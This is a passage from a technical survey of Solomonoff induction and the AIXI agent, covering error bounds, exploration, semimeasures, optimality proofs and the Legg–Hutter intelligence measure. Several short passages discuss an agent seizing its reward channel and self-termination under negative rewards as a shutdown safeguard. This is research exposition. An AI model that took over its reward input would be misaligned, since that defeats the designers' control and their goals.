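For every computable distribution $\mu$, some machine turns coin tosses into samples from $\mu$. Choosing the shortest description of such a machine, and ignoring a constant factor that depends only on $U$, we get the property known as dominance:

$$\xi(x) \;\geq\; 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

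Dominance limits the total prediction error. Suppose the sequence really comes from $\mu$, and measure the gap between the two forecasts at each step by the expected logarithm of their ratio, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When we add these gaps over $n$ steps, the logarithms combine into a single ratio of whole-string probabilities, and dominance bounds that ratio:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \leq \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$$

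The squared error is never larger than this divergence, an inequality that *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also uses. Since the right-hand side does not depend on $n$, the bound holds for an endless sequence:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{x}\big(\mu(x \mid x_{<t}) - \xi(x \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\leq\; \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$$

According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first bound of this kind 14 years after the prior. If a 1,000-bit program computes $\mu$, the total squared error is at most about 693, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 on at most about 69,300 steps. The bound doesn't limit when those steps occur, so some can come very late.

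For a sequence without randomness, such as the binary digits of π, the result is simpler. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the inequality

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \ln \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\leq\; \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$$

where $\mu$ now puts all its probability on the one true sequence. Suppose the predictor always guesses the bit it considers more likely. Whenever it guesses wrong, the true bit had probability at most 1/2, so that step adds at least $\ln 2$ to the sum. The predictor therefore makes at most $K(\mu)$ mistakes, apart from the constant. If a 300-bit program computes π, that is about 300 mistakes over the whole infinite sequence.

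A similar bound applies if each prediction leads to a decision with a loss between 0 and 1. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the expected extra loss compared with a predictor that knows $\mu$ is at most

$$2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L_\mu \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}$$

where $L_\mu$ is the expected total loss of the informed predictor. With a complexity of 1,000 bits and an informed loss of 300,000 over a million steps, the extra loss is at most about 30,000, or 0.03 per step.

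None of these results needs a history to repeat, because each new bit is evidence about which program is running.

However, no program can carry out the method exactly. Sterkenburg gives a short version of a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore cannot be computable.

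### What the choice of machine costs

Any universal machine can serve as $U$, and the prior depends on which one we pick. Suppose a second machine needs a 200-bit prefix to imitate the first. Adding this prefix to programs for the first machine lets them run on the second, so switching to the second raises every complexity by at most 200 bits. The bound on total squared error then rises by at most $200 \ln 2$, or about 139, regardless of the amount of data.

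However, the constant can be enormous. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. For example, a machine might imitate $U$ only if its program starts with a billion zeros. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these predictors, there is some sequence on which they never agree. Such sequences have probability zero under every computable distribution, so they do not contradict the convergence result. However, two predictors can also differ greatly on any finite amount of data.

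Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies Ockham's razor. The proof of convergence uses only dominance, and a mixture $\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ has that property whenever all its weights are positive, because the sum is at least as large as its single term $w_\mu\,\mu(x)$. The proof therefore doesn't require simpler hypotheses to have larger weights. Weights over an infinite list must shrink towards zero, so any such prior gives most hypotheses very little weight, but the list may be in almost any order. The predictions still converge if complicated hypotheses rank above simple ones at the start of the list.

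*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that no such guarantee is known for AIXI, which acts as well as predicts, and that an unlucky choice of machine can make it misbehave drastically.

### Programs that respond to actions

Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, first extended Solomonoff's prior to agents in April 2000. Hutter published a shorter account that December. In place of programs that only write, the new prior uses programs that read actions and write percepts. A program $q$ reads $a_1$, writes $e_1$, reads $a_2$, writes $e_2$, and so on. It must write each percept before it reads the next action, so no percept can depend on actions that come later. Adding up the programs that give a particular series of percepts produces the mixture

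$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t}) = e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The actions stand behind the double bar because $\xi$ gives them no probabilities. The agent chooses them, and the programs respond.

AIXI uses the expectimax formula with $\xi$ in place of the true environment $\mu$. For a lifetime of $m$ steps without discounting, its action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\big[r_t + \ldots + r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

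It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the prior weight of program $q$, which halves with every extra bit.
- $U(q, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}$ selects the programs that would produce exactly these percepts in response to these actions. The percepts from before step $t$ are the ones the agent has really received, so a program that gets any of them wrong drops out.
- $r_t + \ldots + r_m$ is the total reward in one possible future. With discounting, each reward $r_k$ has its weight $\gamma_k$.
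- $\sum_{e_k}$ adds up the possible percepts at step $k$, weighted by the programs that produce them.
- $\max_{a_k}$ picks the best action at step $k$, given everything that would have happened by then.
- $\arg\max_{a_t}$ returns the best first action. The agent takes it, receives the real percept $e_t$, and repeats the calculation for step $t+1$.

The sums and maxima alternate in time order, as they did for the machine with the lamp. The formula does not divide by the probability of the past. That probability is the same for every action the agent could take now, so it does not affect the choice.

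The programs in this sum are deterministic, but together they also cover random environments. Suppose 50 bits of code make $U$ copy the rest of its program into the percepts. Each series of ten coin tosses then has its own 60-bit program, with weight $2^{-60} = 2^{-50} \times 2^{-10}$. A single random environment with weight $2^{-50}$ that gives each series probability $2^{-10}$ would contribute the same amount.

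Grouping programs in this way gives the form that most later work uses:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The two versions agree up to constant factors, so both dominate every computable environment. Agents built on them could still choose differently when actions have nearly equal expected value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the second version, defining AIXI as the optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ in the mixture environment.

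As the agent gains experience, Bayes' rule updates the weights:

$$w_\nu(h_{<t}) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}$$

Environments that predicted the past well gain weight, and the others lose it. A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the candidates, using these updated weights:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h_{<t})\,V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

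Solomonoff's bound carries over with actions as inputs, so the total expected squared difference between $\xi$ and $\mu$ is at most $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, up to a constant. But as Hutter pointed out in the December paper, this covers only the history that occurs. The expectimax formula also requires predictions of what would have followed other actions, which the agent may never learn. Hutter nevertheless expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. He argued for this by analogy with prediction but had no proof. Because AIXI is uncomputable, the same paper also offered AIXItl, a version with limited time and program length.

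### When AIXI explores, and when it does not

Two small examples show how AIXI weighs a possible gain against a possible loss. In both, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one. The agent currently assigns weight 1/3 to an environment in which the risky action always gives a reward of 1, and weight 2/3 to one in which it fails. Under the prior $2^{-K(\nu)}$, these odds of 1 to 2 mean that the first environment is one bit more complex than the second.

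Suppose first that failure is permanent: one risky action leads to reward 0 for ever. Trying it is then worth

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 0 \approx 0.33$$

which is less than the 0.5 from playing safe. Waiting does not help, because the safe action pays the same in both environments and reveals nothing. The weights stay at 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent never tries the risky action. If that action would in fact have worked, the agent receives 0.5 per step for ever when it could have had 1. Its predictions are perfect all the same, since it only ever sees the result of the safe action.

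Now suppose that a failure costs only one step. The agent receives 0 once and can then return to the safe action, which gives a value of $0.1 \cdot 0 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.45$. Trying the risky action is now worth

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 0.45 \approx 0.63$$

so the agent explores. One attempt tells it which environment it is in, and it then keeps the better action.

If a failure lasts one step, exploring is worthwhile when the chance of success is above $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is 1/11 for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and 1/101 for 0.99. A more far-sighted agent gives more weight to the later rewards from a good discovery, so it will explore with a lower chance of success. If failure is permanent, the threshold is 1/2 for every discount factor, because the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain.

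An agent may also be unsure whether a failure would be harmless or a trap. If the chance of success stays at 1/3 and the two kinds of failure share the other 2/3, trying the risky action is better as long as the trap has probability below about 0.30. Above that, the agent always plays safe, so it never learns what the risky action does.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as implicitly resolving the conflict between exploration and exploitation. The examples show how much this depends on the prior. In the first example, making the successful environment two bits simpler changes its odds from 1:2 to 2:1. The risky action is then worth 0.67, and the agent tries it at once. The choice of machine alone can produce a two-bit difference in program length.

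### Programs that stop answering

Some programs write a few percepts and then halt, or run on for ever without writing anything more. They count towards the probability of the history so far but not towards any continuation. Suppose that, after some history and action, programs with 60% of the remaining weight predict reward 1, programs with 30% predict reward 0, and the other 10% write nothing. The probabilities of the next percept then add up to only 0.9. In general,

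$$\sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) \;\leq\; 1$$

A probability assignment that may fall short in this way is a semimeasure.

No algorithm can remove exactly the faulty programs, because it would have to determine which programs will keep writing for ever, a form of the halting problem. No program can therefore list exactly the computable environments whose probabilities always add up to 1. A program can list the larger class that also includes the environments defined by faulty programs, and it can approximate the mixture of that class from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer.

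Sterkenburg asks whether this advantage is worth having. Predicting requires dividing one probability by another, and the resulting predictions can no longer be approximated from below. They can be approximated only in the limit, with no way to tell how close an approximation is. If we have to accept an uncomputable predictor anyway, the mixture of all proper computable distributions is simpler. It also converges whenever the data come from one of them, and its probabilities add up to 1. Solomonoff instead proposed rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. This amounts to ignoring the programs that produce no further output, and it also gives up approximation from below.

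The missing probability is mostly a technical nuisance for a predictor, but it can change an agent's behaviour. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets it as the probability that the agent dies. An agent that receives no percept has no next history to act on, so its interaction with the environment ends.

They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this is the same as entering a state with reward 0 for ever. To prove it, they assign the missing probability to a special percept that repeats endlessly and has reward 0. All probabilities then add up to 1, and the new terms in the value formula are multiplied by zero, so no policy's value changes.

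Because of this fixed zero, subtracting a constant from every reward can change what the agent does. Normally this would not affect any decision, because it lowers the value of every policy equally. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 0.5 at every step and an action that ends the interaction. The values are 0.5 and 0, so it continues. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, continuing has a value of −0.5 while ending still has a value of 0, so the agent ends the interaction. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would shut itself down once it was capable enough to do so. They call the idea tentative and warn that such an agent would be a safety risk in itself.

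Surviving also leads AIXI to underestimate danger. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.01 at every step, and compare it with a safe environment that gives the same percepts. The agent can only ever observe that it is alive. Surviving 100 steps has probability 0.37 in the risky environment and 1 in the safe one, so it shifts the odds towards the safe environment by a factor of 2.7. After 1,000 steps the factor is about 23,000. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero, whatever the real risk. AIXI can still believe in dangers it has avoided, because an agent that always stays away from a cliff gains no evidence that jumping is safe.

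### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest instead that a program that stops producing output may simply make no prediction about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a real chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

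On their alternative, a semimeasure $\nu$ stands for a whole set of probability distributions. The set contains every distribution $p$ that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does, so the missing part may go to any continuation. This set is known as the core of $\nu$. To evaluate a policy, they use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up. For the semimeasures in question and a bounded utility $u$, it equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the core allows:

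$$\oint u \, d\nu^\pi \;=\; \min_{p \,\in\, \mathrm{Core}(\nu^\pi)} \mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

Here $\nu^\pi$ is the semimeasure over histories that results when policy $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case.

If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so the formula gives AIXI's usual value, as the death interpretation does. In other cases the formula and the death interpretation can disagree. One of the paper's examples has two actions, with discount weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... The first action gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise no percept comes and the interaction ends. Always taking the first action has value 1. Under the death interpretation, always taking the second has value 2/3, so the first is better.

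If silence means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking the second action then guarantees 1 per step, plus an extra 1 at each step $t$ that the program reaches without falling silent. That has probability $2^{-t}$, so the total is

$$1 + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac43$$

and the second action is better. Nothing in the ignorance interpretation requires looking at the worst case, however, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. An agent could also average over the possibilities, or rescale as Solomonoff did.

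### From rewards to general utility functions

AIXI maximises a reward signal that arrives through its input channel. Alex Mennen's 2012 *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* points out that such an agent would take control of the channel if it could, to receive good inputs without making anything good happen outside. The paper was one of several early proposals to replace rewards with a utility function.

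Wyeth and Hutter give a rigorous general version. A utility function $u$ assigns a non-negative number to every history, including finite ones that break off. AIXI then maximises expected utility under the mixture:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{\xi,u}, \qquad V^\pi_{\nu,u} = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu[\,u(h)\,]$$

The expectation covers both finite and infinite histories, with the missing probability assigned to the finite ones. Discounted reward is one special case. Another is a utility of $2^{-n}$ if a green light first appears at step $n$ and no red light came before it, and 0 otherwise. In that case, the percepts need not include a reward.

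Because finite histories have their own utilities, the designer must state how good or bad it is for the interaction to end, rather than leaving that value at 0 by default. Wyeth and Hutter note that some of these utility functions have no equivalent as a Choquet integral, so the designer has more freedom than under the ignorance interpretation.

An optimal policy exists if $u$ is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial segment of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. The proof uses the same compactness argument as the one for discounted rewards. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist, as in the cashing-in game without discounting.

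Continuity also keeps the utility bounded when there are finitely many actions and percepts. This matters for a universal prior because unbounded utilities can grow faster than prior weights shrink. A program's weight halves with each extra bit, but a few extra bits can describe a vastly larger number. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) showed that, under certain assumptions, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined.

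A utility function of this kind still depends only on actions and percepts. In the lights example, an agent that put a green filter over its camera would get the same utility as one that turned on a real green light. Wyeth does not expect it to be easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful, and the 2025 paper does not attempt it.

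## 2002 to 2007: The first guarantees for the Bayes-optimal policy

The first optimality proofs for AIXI came in 2002, two years after its definition. They cover any countable class $\mathcal{M}$ with positive weights $w_\nu$, so AIXI is one case. Hutter asked whether any policy does better than the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi^*$ across the whole class, and how far $\pi_\xi^*$ falls short of a policy that knows the true environment $\mu$.

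### Linearity and convexity

Almost everything rests on two facts. The first is the averaging formula given earlier, here with the prior weights. It makes the value of a fixed policy linear in the environment:

$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

We compute a policy's value by multiplying the discounted reward of each possible history by that history's probability and adding the results. The mixture's probability for each history is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, so the policy's value in the mixture is the same weighted average of its values in the candidates.

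The second fact is that the optimal value is convex:

$$V_\xi^* \;\leq\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^*$$

By linearity, the left side is the average of the values that $\pi_\xi^*$ achieves in the candidate environments. In each candidate, $\pi_\xi^*$ can do no better than a policy that is optimal for that candidate. The right side is the value an agent could expect if it knew the true environment before its first action, so the gap between the two sides is the expected value lost by not knowing it.

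The two machines from the earlier example, one sound and one that jams if the agent starts with R, show the size of this gap when both have weight 1/2:

| | Sound machine | Jamming machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with L | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Start with R | 0.41 | 0 | 0.205 |
| Know the machine in advance | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.355 |

The Bayes-optimal agent starts with L and expects 0.30. Knowing the machine would be worth another 0.055.

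### Pareto optimality and the exchange rate

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. To see that $\pi_\xi^*$ has this property, suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ did beat it in this way. Multiplying each environment's value by its positive weight and adding up would give

$$V_\xi^{\tilde\pi} = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{\tilde\pi} \;>\; \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*} = V_\xi^*$$

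which is impossible, because $V_\xi^*$ is the highest value any policy achieves in the mixture.

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but it is a weak one. In the two-machine example, starting with L and starting with R are both Pareto optimal if the agent then plays well. A result from 2015 shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

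A stronger property also excludes policies that would give up a little in a few environments to gain a lot in many others. For every policy $\tilde\pi$,

$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\left(V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*} - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\right) \;\geq\; 0$$

Hutter called this balanced Pareto optimality. By linearity, the sum is $V_\xi^* - V_\xi^{\tilde\pi}$, which cannot be negative. If $\tilde\pi$ does worse than $\pi_\xi^*$ in only one environment $\lambda$, by an amount $d$, then its gain in any other environment $\eta$ is at most

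$$\frac{w_\lambda}{w_\eta}\, d$$

Switching from L to R loses 0.30 on the jamming machine and gains 0.11 on the sound one. With equal weights on the two machines, the gain would have to exceed 0.30 for R to be the better start. If the sound machine had weight 3/4, a gain there would count three times as much as an equal loss on the jamming machine. Any gain above 0.10 would then favour R, so L could no longer be the Bayes-optimal start.

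Under the prior $2^{-K(\nu)}$, the most a rival policy can gain in a complex environment for each unit it loses in a simpler one doubles with every bit of difference in complexity. If the environments differ by ten bits, a policy that loses 0.001 in the simpler one might gain almost 1 in the more complex one. A policy that loses 1 in the more complex environment can gain at most 1/1,024 in the simpler one. The guarantee is therefore strong in simple environments and very weak in much more complex ones. It also gives no independent reason to trust the weights, since, as Leike points out, balanced Pareto optimality is equivalent to Bayes optimality.

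### The self-optimising theorem

Neither property limits how much reward the agent loses in the true environment. Self-optimisation does limit this loss when each of the first $m$ steps has weight $1/m$, so that the value is the average reward over a lifetime of $m$ steps. A policy is self-optimising for a class if its shortfall $V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi$ goes to zero in every environment of the class as $m$ grows. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

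The proof compares $\pi_\xi^*$ with a self-optimising policy $\tilde\pi$:

$$w_\mu\left(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi^*}\right) \;\leq\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*}\right) \;\leq\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\right)$$

The first step adds the shortfalls in the other environments, none of which is negative. The second holds because the policy with the highest average value also has the lowest average shortfall. The right side goes to zero even if the class is infinite, because finitely many environments have all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight, and for a long enough lifetime $\tilde\pi$ falls short by less than $\varepsilon$ in each of them. The others add at most $\varepsilon$ in total, since no shortfall exceeds 1. Dividing by $w_\mu$ completes the proof.

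The theorem only requires that $\tilde\pi$ exists, so the agent never has to find it. If $\tilde\pi$ falls short by at most $\delta$ everywhere, the Bayes-optimal policy falls short by at most $\delta/w_\mu$. This bound can be very loose when $w_\mu$ is small. For an environment with weight $2^{-20}$, it is about a million times $\delta$.

This version also compares different policies for different lifetimes. From the first step, an agent that plans for a million steps may act differently than one that plans for two million, so the theorem does not describe a single agent that improves over time.

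Hutter's second version does, using discounted future value. It replaces the prior weights in the inequality with the updated weights $w_\nu(h_{<t})$, which raises a new problem: if the true environment's weight sank to zero, dividing by it would make the bound useless. That weight equals $w_\mu$ divided by the ratio $\xi/\mu$ of the two probabilities of the percepts so far. When the next percept comes from $\mu$, the expected factor by which this ratio changes is

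$$\sum_{e_t} \mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)} \;\leq\; 1$$

where the sum covers the percepts that $\mu$ allows. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average settles at a finite value with probability 1, so the true environment always keeps some weight. The chance that its weight ever falls to a hundredth of the prior weight is at most 1%.

The condition, however, requires the comparison policies to approach the optimal value from the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent itself produces. These histories are hard to characterise, so one usually has to prove the condition for every possible sequence of past actions, including very bad ones.

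### Application to Markov decision processes

Hutter applied the theorem to MDPs in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. He called them ergodic, but with finitely many states the condition is the weaker one that this account has called communicating. To show that a self-optimising policy exists, he sketched a crude one:

1. Act at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps and count the transitions.
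2. Estimate the transition probabilities from these counts.
3. For the rest of the lifetime, follow the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact.

The random phase takes up a fraction $m^{2/3}/m = m^{-1/3}$ of the lifetime. The estimates have an error of about $1/\sqrt{m^{2/3}}$, which is also $m^{-1/3}$. With a lifetime of a million steps, the agent explores for 10,000 of them, and the losses from exploration and from estimation errors are each around 1%, up to constants.

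The constants can be enormous. Hutter's argument uses a lower bound of $(p/A)^{S-1}$ on the chance of reaching a particular state by random actions within $S-1$ steps, where $p$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. With ten states, four actions and $p = 0.1$, this bound is about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. Hutter did not try to optimise the method, and the regret bounds for finite MDPs described earlier are much better.

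The theorem shows that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising for any countable class of these MDPs, such as all those with rational transition probabilities. For a finite class, its average shortfall is at most a constant times $m^{-1/3}/w_\mu$. Even if the constant is 1, a prior weight of $w_\mu = 2^{-20}$ means that this bound only drops below 1 after about $10^{18}$ steps, so it gives very little information about how soon the agent learns.

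For discounted value, the result requires $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t \to 1$, so that the effective horizon grows without limit. The weights $1/t^2$ satisfy this. At step 1,000, the next ten steps carry only about 1% of the remaining weight, and this share keeps shrinking, so the agent can explore for longer and longer periods without losing much of the remaining value. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, the next ten steps always carry 65% of the remaining weight.

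This explains the earlier bandit example, in which an agent with geometric discounting permanently abandoned the better lever. With the weights $1/t^2$ and a countable class that contains the true success rate, the agent's future value approaches the optimum, so the agent cannot abandon the better lever for good. Hutter believed this result was new even for bandits.

The theorem also covers environments that are not MDPs, if a self-optimising policy exists. Hutter's examples include repeated games, some POMDPs and environments where the next percept depends on a fixed number of recent steps. The lock that gives a reward for left, right, left is an example of the last type.

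### When no policy can succeed

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a pair of environments for which no self-optimising policy exists. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and only the first choice matters. In $\mu_0$, action 0 leads to heaven, with reward 1 for ever, and action 1 leads to hell, with reward 0 for ever. In $\mu_1$ it is the other way round.

Suppose a policy starts with action 0 with probability $p$. Its value is $p$ in $\mu_0$ and $1-p$ in $\mu_1$, while the optimal value in both is 1. The shortfalls are

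$$V_{\mu_0}^* - V_{\mu_0}^\pi = 1 - p, \qquad V_{\mu_1}^* - V_{\mu_1}^\pi = p$$

They add up to 1 for every policy and every lifetime, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Each environment is an MDP with a few states, and very short programs generate both, so the class of all computable environments contains them. Therefore no policy, including AIXI, is self-optimising for that class.

Hutter responded by looking for relative results, which would show that if some policy has a desirable property in a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy has it too. He argued that an agent cannot be blamed for failing at a task that no policy can do. He also suggested counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, so that going to hell would count as one mistake. He expected AIXI's share of wrong decisions to go to zero in every environment "of relevance", though later work found computable environments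 in which AIXI keeps falling short of optimal behaviour.

Even without traps, acting can be much harder than predicting. In another of Hutter's examples, one action out of $N$ always gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. Whatever order the agent tries them in, it fails $N-1$ times if the rewarded action comes last. If it takes 20 bits to specify an action, that is about a million failures. A predictor of an unknown sequence with a complexity of 20 bits makes only about 20 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight, whereas a failed action may rule out just one candidate. The number of errors can therefore grow like $2^{K(\mu)}$, and a useful bound on lost reward has to depend on more than the environment's complexity.

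### What the agent learns about its own policy

One form of learning is guaranteed even in classes with traps. Whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows, the mixture's estimate of that policy's value becomes correct:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here the histories come from $\pi$ acting in $\mu$. Hutter proved a weaker version, with convergence in expectation, in his 2005 book. The version above is from Leike's thesis.

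A value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so the values of one policy in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any future event. Since $\xi$ dominates $\mu$, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 implies that the distance between their forecasts of the entire future goes to zero with probability 1.

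The result holds only along the path the agent takes. The earlier agent that never tries the risky action is an example. If that action would in fact have worked, the agent's estimates compare with the truth as follows:

| Policy | Value in the mixture | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the risk | 0.33 | 1 |

The first estimate is exactly right. The second stays wrong, however long the agent lives.

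Hutter considered a condition under which the agent's decisions would improve along with its predictions, at least for a bounded horizon. The condition is that the error in predicting the results of untried actions never exceeds a constant times the error for the action taken. Guessing the next bit of a sequence meets it, since the reward for one guess reveals what the other would have earned. Hutter acknowledged that some relevant environments violate the condition.

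### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

The weighted average that AIXI maximises also became a proposed definition of intelligence. Shane Legg, then Hutter's doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, developed it with him, first in the short paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* and then at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

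$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward without discounting. Legg and Hutter limited total reward instead of using a discount function because they wanted a single measure, and any fixed horizon would be too short for some task. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

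They illustrated the measure with a series of simple agents. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a low score, because it does very well in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. An agent that only records which action was followed by the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it learns simple patterns in many environments.

That agent fails when the reward at step $k$ is $2^{-k}$ if its action differs from its previous one and 0 otherwise, because it does not remember its last action. An agent with that memory still fails in a playground where resting at step $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, while climbing the slide gives nothing at step $k$ but lets the agent slide down at the next step for a reward of $2^{-(k+1)}$. Climbing and sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting for the same two steps, but only an agent that looks two steps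 ahead can discover this. In general, each added ability raises the score. For more complex agents, Legg and Hutter conceded that it is usually difficult to establish which one scores higher.

The measure rewards sensible choices on average, even though they sometimes end badly. In one of their examples, a questioner offers a player twenty banknotes, one at a time, and the player must say yes to win each note. After a few rounds, any intelligent player will say yes every time, but at the thirteenth note the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player too dim to notice the pattern might survive, so a score based on this game alone would favour that player. The weighted sum, however, gives more weight to the simpler game without the gun.

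By linearity, $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in a universal mixture, up to a constant factor. AIXI maximises that value, so it has the highest score by definition, which is no evidence that the measure captures intelligence. That claim must rest on the informal definition and on examples like those above. The score is also uncomputable, and Legg and Hutter noted that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents.

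*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. Each complex environment does have little weight, but the number of environments grows rapidly with complexity, so their combined weight shrinks far more slowly than their individual weights. Their total contribution depends on the reference machine.

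### How researchers state AIXI's optimality now

Claims about AIXI have become more modest over time. In 2007, Hutter wrote that he firmly believed it was universally optimal. He also suggested that one might regard it as optimal by construction, just as statisticians accept the Bayesian solution of a bandit problem once they accept its prior. In his 2012 review, he listed what had been proved: AIXI learns to predict correctly, it is Pareto optimal, and a variant of it is self-optimising. He still thought AIXI was probably optimal in stronger senses.

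*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter and Legg, gives "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". No other agent has a higher expected reward when the environments are weighted by the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. This property is called balanced Pareto optimality and is equivalent to having the highest Legg–Hutter score.

The paper also explains how to compare AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without data, so a fair comparison would first give it the model's training data. Even then, a more specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI's advantage is certain only as the tests come to cover all computable tasks. The paper acknowledges the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems that have to be useful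 in ours. It notes that restricting the class of worlds would require additional strong assumptions, and that choosing a different universal Turing machine is a milder option.

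## 2009 to 2016: Approximations that run, and states built from histories

No computer can run AIXI, and even AIXI*tl*, its time-limited version, is far too slow to use. From 2009, Hutter and his colleagues tried two more practical approaches. In the first, they kept AIXI's design but averaged over a smaller class of environments and sampled some futures instead of searching them all. In the second, they looked for a short summary of the history that could serve as the state of a small MDP.

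### Averaging over billions of memory models

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues presented MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical approximation of AIXI. CTW stands for context tree weighting, a method for predicting bits that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995.

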